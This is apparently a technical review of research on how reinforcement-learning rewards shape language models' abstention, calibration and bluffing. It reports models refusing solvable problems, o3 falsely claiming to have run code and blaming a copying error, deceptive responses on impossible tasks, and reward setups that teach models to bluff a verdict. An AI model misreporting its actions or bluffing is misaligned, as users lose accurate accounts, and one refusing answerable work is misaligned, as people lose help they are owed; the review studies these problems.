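After ordinary RLVR, eleven of the twelve refusal rates were below 10%. Shi and colleagues tested the same models before training, so this is direct evidence that RLVR reduces abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. However, the models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and 20%, and ordinary RLVR eliminated most of those refusals.

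The two copies of each model differed only in a tenth of their training data, so that tenth caused the difference in refusals. The result also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce guessing. Ordinary training had no problems that rewarded abstaining, and adding some was enough for three of the four models.

The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems, but with 30% its average refusal rate jumped to about 90%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already sometimes produces, and a small mathematics model may almost never write "I don't know". The speed of learning fits this explanation, since the chat models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, took 100 to 150.

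The loss in accuracy was mostly small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model lost more than 5 points, and on MATH-500 the three Qwen models lost nothing. Losses on AMC23 were larger, up to 10 points, but it has only 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points. The smallest model had the largest loss even though it had hardly learned to refuse, which suggests that excessive refusal wasn't the cause. Chance or training on fewer ordinary problems seems more likely. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

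Some of the unanswerable problems were faulty. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes correct. The other 13% or so were faulty, which means that about 1.3% of all the training data rewarded "I don't know" on a problem that may have had an answer. That figure is rough because the reviewers' final agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Faulty problems are less likely to have affected the test scores, because people had verified the altered problems in the test.

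More importantly, Shi and colleagues didn't report how often the models refused questions they could have answered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still solved 85% of GSM8K, a mathematics test, so it can't have refused more than 15% of it. There is no such limit for factual questions, because the SelfAware test contained only unanswerable ones. A model that refused every factual question would score 100% on it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. A general readiness to write "I don't know" would also produce the transfer from mathematics to facts, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

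Models can also abstain too often. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained with a heavy penalty for wrong answers abstained on at least 99% of GSM8K problems, including ones it had previously solved in every attempt. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so how often a model abstained depended much more on the model than on whether the question could be answered. Some newer training rewards are designed to prevent excessive abstention. The one in *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes refusing a solvable problem and gives extra reward for correctly naming the missing information.

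### Abstention in larger models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. In one, the user says a dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight. The paper counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for the dog's weight. It measured recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

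Their best-known result is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average covers only two models, s1.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, each compared with the chat model its developers started from. Both learned to reason by supervised training, so the 24% doesn't measure the effect of RLVR.

Tulu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested each copy and found that abstention generally improved during supervised and preference training, then fell after RLVR. This supports the hallucination tax using a model that a different team trained for a different purpose. However, the result comes from a single training recipe, and half of the RLVR prompts trained constraint-following, so the fall can't be attributed to training on mathematics.

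For questions that lacked necessary context, such as the one about the dog, the sharpest drop came earlier, during supervised training. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the supervised data contained too few questions of this kind. If they are right, a model can come to abstain less often even without a reward for guessing, because it was trained on too few examples of when to abstain.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. An outcome reward would be expected to produce this behavior, because it doesn't penalize doubt in the reasoning but gives no credit for abstaining in the final answer. But the distilled models behaved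 this way too, so this doesn't prove that a reward caused it.

The problem persisted in newer models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six reasoning models with chat versions and told every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and abstained than the chat versions did. They needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning afterward.

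The comparisons by Tsvilodub and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that reasoning training causes the gap. One of the reasoning models is a distilled Llama, and another is Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without thinking. The researchers then trained four small reasoning models with a GRPO reward that discourages reasoning after the model has settled whether anything is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the chains of thought became 44% shorter.

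Longer reasoning may itself make abstention less likely, whatever the training. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 think for 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, it solved more problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 also abstained less with more reasoning effort when it had to judge from an image of the scene whether a robot could carry out an instruction. Perhaps a longer chain of thought gives a model more opportunities to fill a gap with an assumption, as in the blackboard problem, where a model assumed there were 18 integers.

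### Claims about actions

A model can also falsely claim to have done something. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, describes conversations in which o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. In one, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number it claimed to have tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

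Transluce suggested that outcome rewards might be partly responsible. A reward for correct answers encourages blind guessing, and it is the same whether or not the model describes its method truthfully. Pretending to run code might even help on some training problems, if writing out the steps of an imaginary program leads the model to the right answer more often. Transluce had no access to OpenAI's training runs, so it couldn't test these ideas.

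Another of its hypotheses is that the false claims arise because OpenAI's reasoning models lose their earlier chains of thought as a conversation continues, a cause unrelated to rewards. When a user asks how o3 reached an answer two messages ago, the model no longer has the reasoning that produced it and may invent a plausible account. If that is the main cause, keeping the earlier reasoning available should reduce the false claims without any change to training.

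## Can a reward make it pay to admit ignorance?

The usual RLVR reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A developer can separate the two by making wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)p - L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

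$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The model should answer when its chance of being right is above 1/2 if L = 1, or above 3/4 if L = 3. With the ordinary reward, L = 0, the threshold is 0. *Honesty Is a Race* calls this threshold rule Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error.

### One penalty, different models

The threshold is the same for every model, but models differ in how often they reach it. In one set of experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. After training, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B abstained on 78% of the questions and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on 16%.

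The likely reason is that Granite had answered 47% of questions correctly before training and Qwen 68%. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should treat every question as average. Granite's average was just below the threshold of 1/2, and Qwen's was well above it. When Jha and colleagues set the reward for abstaining at 0.3, the threshold rose to 0.65. Granite then abstained on every question and Qwen on 41%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its correct ones also fell, from 65% to 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but these changes are much larger.

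On mathematics problems without answer options, the reward did not get Granite to abstain. The model had almost never written "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore added supervised training in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong and got 35% right. The original model got 54% wrong and 46% right.

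For *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of a model for each penalty. These are their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Some entries are calculated from the others.

| Penalty L | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

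The small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by one point. The large penalty prevented a few more wrong answers but also removed about a quarter of the correct ones. On logic puzzles, a smaller model with L = 20 stopped answering altogether.

No copy is best for every use. On the logic puzzles, the unpenalized copy averaged 0.84 points per question when wrong answers lost no points and −2.36 when each lost 20. The L = 10 copy averaged 0.56 under the harsher rule. Mohamadi and colleagues also used the copies in sequence, giving each problem to the most cautious copy first and passing it to the next whenever a copy abstained. This solved 90% of the MATH problems with an average of 1.6 calls. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalized copy solved 91% but used ten times as many calls.

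### Penalties for false facts

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the L = 1 rule to factual questions. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and trained copies with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward for comparison. When the models had to answer from memory, Llama got 43% of the CRAG questions right and 57% wrong with the ordinary reward. With TruthRL, it got 39% right and 16% wrong, and abstained on 45%. The drop in correct answers was larger for Qwen, which got 35% right and 65% wrong with the ordinary reward, and 25% right and 9% wrong with TruthRL.

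Wei and colleagues summarize their results in a truthfulness score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. TruthRL's reward trains the model to maximize this same score, which partly explains its lead over other methods, so the separate percentages are more informative.

Llama also became more cautious on questions from other sources. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, its false answers fell from 49% before training to 31%, and it still got 44% right. Because all of these questions have answers, this test, unlike SelfAware, can reveal whether a model is simply refusing more often. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Llama abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got slightly more right than before.

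MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, was harder. Llama's false answers fell from 65% to 16%, but it got only 8% of the questions right. It was therefore right on about a third of the questions it answered, though under this reward it should have answered only when it had a better than even chance of being right. It had become much more cautious but was still overconfident on this set.

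*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a reward that depends on what the model can do at that point in training. The method checks whether any answer in the GRPO group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the ordinary reward instead, because a model that meets many questions it can't yet answer may otherwise learn to abstain on everything.

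Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions and tested them on that dataset and others, including BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. Each cell in this table of Llama's results gives the percentages of answers that were correct, false and withheld.

| Reward | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
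| Right or wrong | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| TruthRL | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 |

Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces hallucination without sacrificing accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model. But KARL also made the model more cautious, so its share of correct answers on NaturalQuestions was about 14 points below the 56% that the same model reached with ordinary RLVR.

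KARL favors answering at a lower chance of being right than TruthRL does. If the model gets a question right a quarter of the time, a group of eight attempts will include a correct one in 90% of cases (1 − 0.75⁸), so KARL will usually penalize abstaining even though three quarters of the answers are false. This probably explains why KARL gave more correct answers and more false ones. Which is better again depends on how many correct answers a false one should cancel. If it cancels one, KARL scores 26 points per 100 questions on NaturalQuestions and the TruthRL reward scores 23. If it cancels three, KARL scores −7 and the TruthRL reward about 0.

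The effect on BioASQ shows that KARL's caution also extended beyond its training questions. The effect was weaker for Qwen, whose false answers fell from 35% to 22% on BioASQ and only from 11.1% to 10.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how likely it is to be right, leaving the reader to decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it earns

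$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different statements of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
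| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Stating the true figure, 0.6, earns the most on average. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The subtracted term is zero when q equals p, leaving p², which grows with the chance of being right. The model therefore does best by picking its most probable answer and stating its true confidence in it.

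This reward gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence. Such an answer is perfectly calibrated but earns 0, which is never more than the p² an honest answer earns on average. Some other scoring rules do create this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

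Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs to answer from. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | Other sets: correct | Calibration error |
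|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

These measurements compare one model before and after training, so they also give some evidence of how ordinary RLVR affects calibration. Calibration got worse on unfamiliar questions but improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose so much. The RLVR model seems to have reported confidence near 100% almost every time, since accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% in both settings. Prompting it to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped only a little, reducing calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

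RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it elsewhere. Its calibration partly carried over to other datasets, where its calibration error was half that of the untrained model. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Training on mathematics gave similar results, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for ordinary RLVR.

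A model can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it had claimed 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer, its error would have been near zero, but readers couldn't have told which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. RLCR scored 69% on HotpotQA and 68% elsewhere, compared with 50% for random guessing, which is useful but modest.

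The same caution applies to the results of Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards of this kind. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated if it reports low confidence in every answer.

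Wu and colleagues also connected confidence rewards to the penalty rule. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence reaches some threshold, and the penalty L is set to match that threshold. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, averaging the suitably scaled penalty rewards gives exactly the RLCR formula, so RLCR in effect trains for all penalties at once.

### Letting the user set the threshold

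Another way to avoid a fixed penalty is to put the confidence threshold in the prompt. The user asks for, say, 75% reliability, and the model answers only if it is at least 75% confident. In training, a target t corresponds to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is 3 for a target of 75%.

Early attempts didn't work. Wu and colleagues gave each training problem a random target, but the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the target was. Mohamadi and colleagues had only slightly more success. When they varied the penalty in the prompt, the abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points, compared with a 34-point difference between separately trained copies.

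*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. That division matters little when every reward is 0 or 1, but here it erases the size of the penalty, L. Take a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions. If L = 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions. If L = 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, with a mean of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the advantages are the same. The model therefore gets the same update for a confidence target of 50% (L = 1) as for one of 90% (L = 9). Only groups containing all of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups were rare.

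He and colleagues removed the division, but a few high-target questions could then dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. So they gradually shrank the rewards for high targets. By the end of training, with a target of 90%, a correct answer earned a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged. When they put the division back, the model stopped responding to the target, which is good evidence for their explanation.

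The method, RLEC, trains models on an even mix of mathematics and HotpotQA questions. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. With the target at zero, it solved nearly as many problems as a model trained with ordinary RLVR.

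How well the method carries over depends on the kind of question. He and colleagues tested ten accuracy targets from 0 to 90% and averaged how far the model fell short of them. For their 30-billion-parameter model, the average shortfall was 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test that wasn't part of the training. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it was 36.8 points. That implies the model was right on roughly 9% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer all of them. The model withheld many answers, but it was barely better than chance at choosing which. A model trained with RLCR on the same data had almost the same shortfall.

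He et al. note that errors on SimpleQA tend to come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room to distinguish solvable questions from unsolvable ones. But missing knowledge is also the most common reason to say "I don't know". A model that could detect when it lacked the knowledge would have answered a few of these questions and got most of those answers right.

### Training on impossible tasks

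According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a related reward in a commercial model. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't available. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as an image the user was asking about.

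To test the result, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It counted 87% of o3's responses as deceptive and 9% of GPT-5's. The other tests used broken browsing tools, impossible coding tasks and AbstentionBench. The table shows the share of deceptive responses for the first three tests, so lower is better. For AbstentionBench, it shows the share of questions on which the model correctly abstained, so higher is better.

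| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The largest gains came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was 9 points on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, including ones with false premises. This fits the idea that the model mainly learned to report the kinds of obstacle it had met in training, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways and OpenAI published no comparison with a copy that lacked this training.

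Honesty about missing inputs also did little to make the larger GPT-5 reasoning model admit when it didn't know an answer. On SimpleQA, without web access, it answered 40% of the questions falsely, against 46% for o3. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model improved far more, with 26% false answers against 75% for o4-mini, and its accuracy was only 2 points lower, at 22%. OpenAI doesn't explain why the smaller model learned to abstain and the larger one mostly didn't.

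OpenAI has continued to report on deception, including in a section of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it tested for the deceptive behaviors described in the GPT-5 card and for two more that it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking the user for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

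## When does a half-checkable reward teach a model to bluff?

For some questions, a computer can verify one answer but not the other. Suppose a model reviewing a program says it has a bug and gives an input that makes it fail. A computer can confirm the claim by running the program on that input. If the model says the program is correct, tests can't confirm that, because an untried input might still make the program fail. A developer training a code reviewer with RLVR therefore has to decide what reward to give for the verdict "correct".

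In November 2026, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov studied the effect of rewarding that verdict without checking it, in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their models saw short Python functions, each with a description of what it should do. Half of the functions were correct, and each of the others had one small change that broke it. For example, one broken function computed a term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. A model could answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, such as a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, where the function returns 7 instead of 9. This earned a reward r if the counterexample worked and nothing if it didn't. Answering CORRECT earned a reward b whether or not the function was broken.

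Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when the model answers CORRECT on a buggy program. An attempt is an answer of BUGGY with a counterexample. Of the attempts on buggy programs, p is the share whose counterexample works, measured before reinforcement learning.

### The payoff ratio

For example, a group of eight answers to one buggy program might contain four bluffs and four attempts, three of which work. If each bluff receives a reward of b = 0.3 and each working attempt receives r, the bluffs total 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the attempts total 3r. With r = 0.5, the attempts total 1.5, so GRPO makes attempts more likely. With r = 0.38, they total only 1.14, so GRPO makes bluffs more likely, even though three of the four attempts found the bug.

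On average a bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr. In a group of n answers with k bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

The mix of answers affects how strongly training favors attempts or bluffs, but not which it favors. Training favors attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1. This is Chow's rule again, with a measured success rate in place of the model's confidence.

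The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as did all of the training runs. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold from pr/b = 1 to about 0.77, the point where r equals b. If r is only slightly above b, the rewards in a group of bluffs and successful attempts are almost equal, and dividing by their tiny spread turns a small preference for attempts into a large one. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this prediction by training.

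### The pull of the correct programs

The comparison so far considers only buggy programs. On a correct program, CORRECT is the right answer and no counterexample can work, so training makes CORRECT more likely. That change carries over to the buggy programs, because the same parameters produce both verdicts. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy programs only if

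$$\tilde{p} \times \frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The term κ is the pull of the correct programs:

$$\kappa = s \times \frac{W_o}{W_t} \times \frac{c}{b}$$

p̃ is the success rate, with most weight on the programs where the model is undecided. W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is on the buggy and correct programs, respectively. Each program contributes h(1 − h), where h is the model's probability of answering BUGGY, so a program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split and nothing if it always gives the same verdict. The payoff gap c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task c equals b, so the two cancel.

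The remaining term, s, compares how far updates on correct programs and updates on other buggy programs move the verdict on a buggy program. Bottman and Oblomkov measured it from the models' gradients. It was 0.89 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.99 for Phi-3.5-mini, so an update on either kind of program moved the verdict on both kinds almost equally, and κ was therefore nearly 1 at the start of training. With the ordinary success rate p in place of p̃, the payoff ratio had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

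As training continues, the model becomes sure of its verdicts on correct programs, W_o shrinks, and κ falls towards 0. The full condition therefore determines how a run starts, while the simple comparison with 1 should determine where it ends, if the model still makes some attempts by then.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language, instead of code. The model gets facts and if-then rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. A proof certifies the answer DERIVABLE, and a full list of everything that follows from the facts and rules certifies UNDERIVABLE. A program can check both, but the reward for DERIVABLE without a valid proof is deliberately set to b = 0.6 so that this answer stands in for CORRECT. Honesty is the share of underivable problems that the model calls underivable. A run counts as surviving if honesty is at least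 60% at its last evaluation and as collapsed if it is at most 20%.

On problems with proofs three levels deep, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started with p = 0.66. At r/b = 1.39, its payoff ratio was 1.39 × 0.66 = 0.92. None of the three runs survived, and they ended at 20%, 36% and 47% honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov then first trained the same starting model with a reward for valid certificates only, which they call sharpening. This raised p to 0.77 and the payoff ratio to 1.07, with r and b unchanged. All three runs from the sharpened model survived, ending at 78–82% honesty.

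The two models started about equally honest, at 94% and 97%, so initial honesty doesn't explain the result. The higher success rate may not fully explain it, because sharpening also made the model more confident in its verdicts on derivable problems, which lowers κ.

The last of the seven conditions used school mathematics problems and the abstention rewards discussed earlier. In that condition, the model receives the sure payoff for answering "I don't know", and collapse means refusing problems it can solve. The last two columns give the nearest payoff ratios at which every run collapsed or every run survived.

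| Task and model | p | All collapse at | All survive at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | no such ratio found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

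No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good record for a prediction with no fitted constants, but some of the tests were weak. The code results are consistent with any threshold between 0.95 and 2, and most of the ratios in the table are each based on only one run.

### A race between bluffs and attempts

In two of the conditions, some runs recovered at ratios slightly below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the ratio changing during training. The checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at them and p rises. If p rises enough before bluffs have replaced the attempts, the run recovers.

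One experiment tested this by replacing the checker with a lottery. Any attempt, valid or not, received a reward of r with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward per attempt was the same at the start, but making better attempts did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of Datalog runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. This difference would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test), although all nine pairs came from versions of one small model.

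The success rates also support the explanation. At a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs with a checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. Meanwhile, their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the current ratio to about 1.06. A comparison with the starting model on the same problems attributes about 11 of 12 percentage points to real improvement rather than to attempting only easy problems.

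Close to the threshold, survival depends partly on luck. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs survived. Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race, which gave each run of the depth-3 model at 0.92 a 4–13% chance of surviving. They recorded this forecast before starting the runs. None of the three survived, but this is weak confirmation, since any forecast of a low survival rate would have fit the result. The simulation also predicted that the runs with a checker would stay more honest than the lottery runs, and they did from step 60 onwards.

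A model that always bluffs has little chance of learning to stop, because GRPO learns by comparing answers and the model no longer produces any other kind. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this for rewards that give a guaranteed amount for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. As one outcome approaches certainty, the push towards the others shrinks to zero. In their maze experiments, a small network could earn 1 for reaching the goal or a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. The network soon stopped trying to reach the goal when the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, and it stopped retreating when that reward was 0.1.

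The penalty for drifting from the reference model does not necessarily prevent such a collapse, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. In their analysis of abstention, the pull back towards the reference model weakens by the same factor as the reward's push. Within ten training steps, their language models stopped answering questions that they could still solve.

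### The early dip and the ceiling

The code runs show how the correct programs affect training. This table gives the share of held-out buggy programs that each model called buggy, the share of correct programs it called correct, and the average of the two. The average equals overall accuracy because the test set has as many buggy programs as correct ones. The runs lasted 100 steps, except Phi's at 1.25, which lasted 200.

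| Payoff ratio | Qwen: buggy | Qwen: correct | Qwen: overall | Phi: buggy | Phi: correct | Phi: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 70% |

At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen caught 66% of the buggy programs at the start, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30. The rate stayed near zero until about step 60, then rose to 39%. Stopping the run at step 40 would have made it look as if the reward taught only bluffing. On the easier Datalog problems, honesty fell less, from 99% to 84–94%, and then returned to 99%.

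Bottman and Oblomkov tested their explanation of the dip by training Qwen at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, which sets κ to 0. The dip disappeared, and the model caught 92% of the buggy programs after 10 steps. But training no longer rewarded the model for answering CORRECT on correct programs, and by step 30 it called every one of them buggy.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in debugging. The researchers trained models of up to 27 billion parameters to repair buggy programs, rewarding them only on whether the repaired program passed its tests. When the models were asked to repair programs that were already correct, training reduced the share they left unchanged from 31% to 19% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 31% to 27% for the largest. Most of the unnecessary edits did no damage that the tests could detect. Adding a reward for changing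 only the lines that needed changing raised the share left unchanged to between 46% and 52%, even though the training data still contained no correct programs.

Rewarding attempts too heavily has a similar effect when the training set includes correct programs. The push towards BUGGY spreads from the buggy programs to the correct ones and eventually outweighs the push in the other direction. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate from the measured gradients that this happens above a payoff ratio of about 2.2. They trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3. At 2, both models still called correct programs correct about as often as before training. At 3, they did so only about half of the time, after the rate had fallen as low as 13% for Qwen and 30% for Phi.

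The ratio must be about 2.1 to avoid the early dip, which on code leaves almost no room below the ceiling. Even at a ratio of 2, overall accuracy rose by only a few points, which could be chance. The gain was clearer for counterexamples, whose success rate rose from 73% to 80% for Qwen and from 71% to 77% for Phi.

Bottman and Oblomkov compare the ceiling with a result from *Euston*, in which Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tell true mathematical statements from corrupted ones. After training, it called 51.5% of the true statements false, up from 38.5%. This is a poor parallel, because the untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that, of the true statements the model did judge, the share it called false fell from about 65% before training to 52% afterwards.

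### Paying generously first

If p rises and κ falls during training, a developer can start with a high reward r for attempts and lower it later. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because the trained model succeeded more often, its ratio at that reward was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps and avoided the deep dip in honesty seen in runs that used the lower reward from the start.

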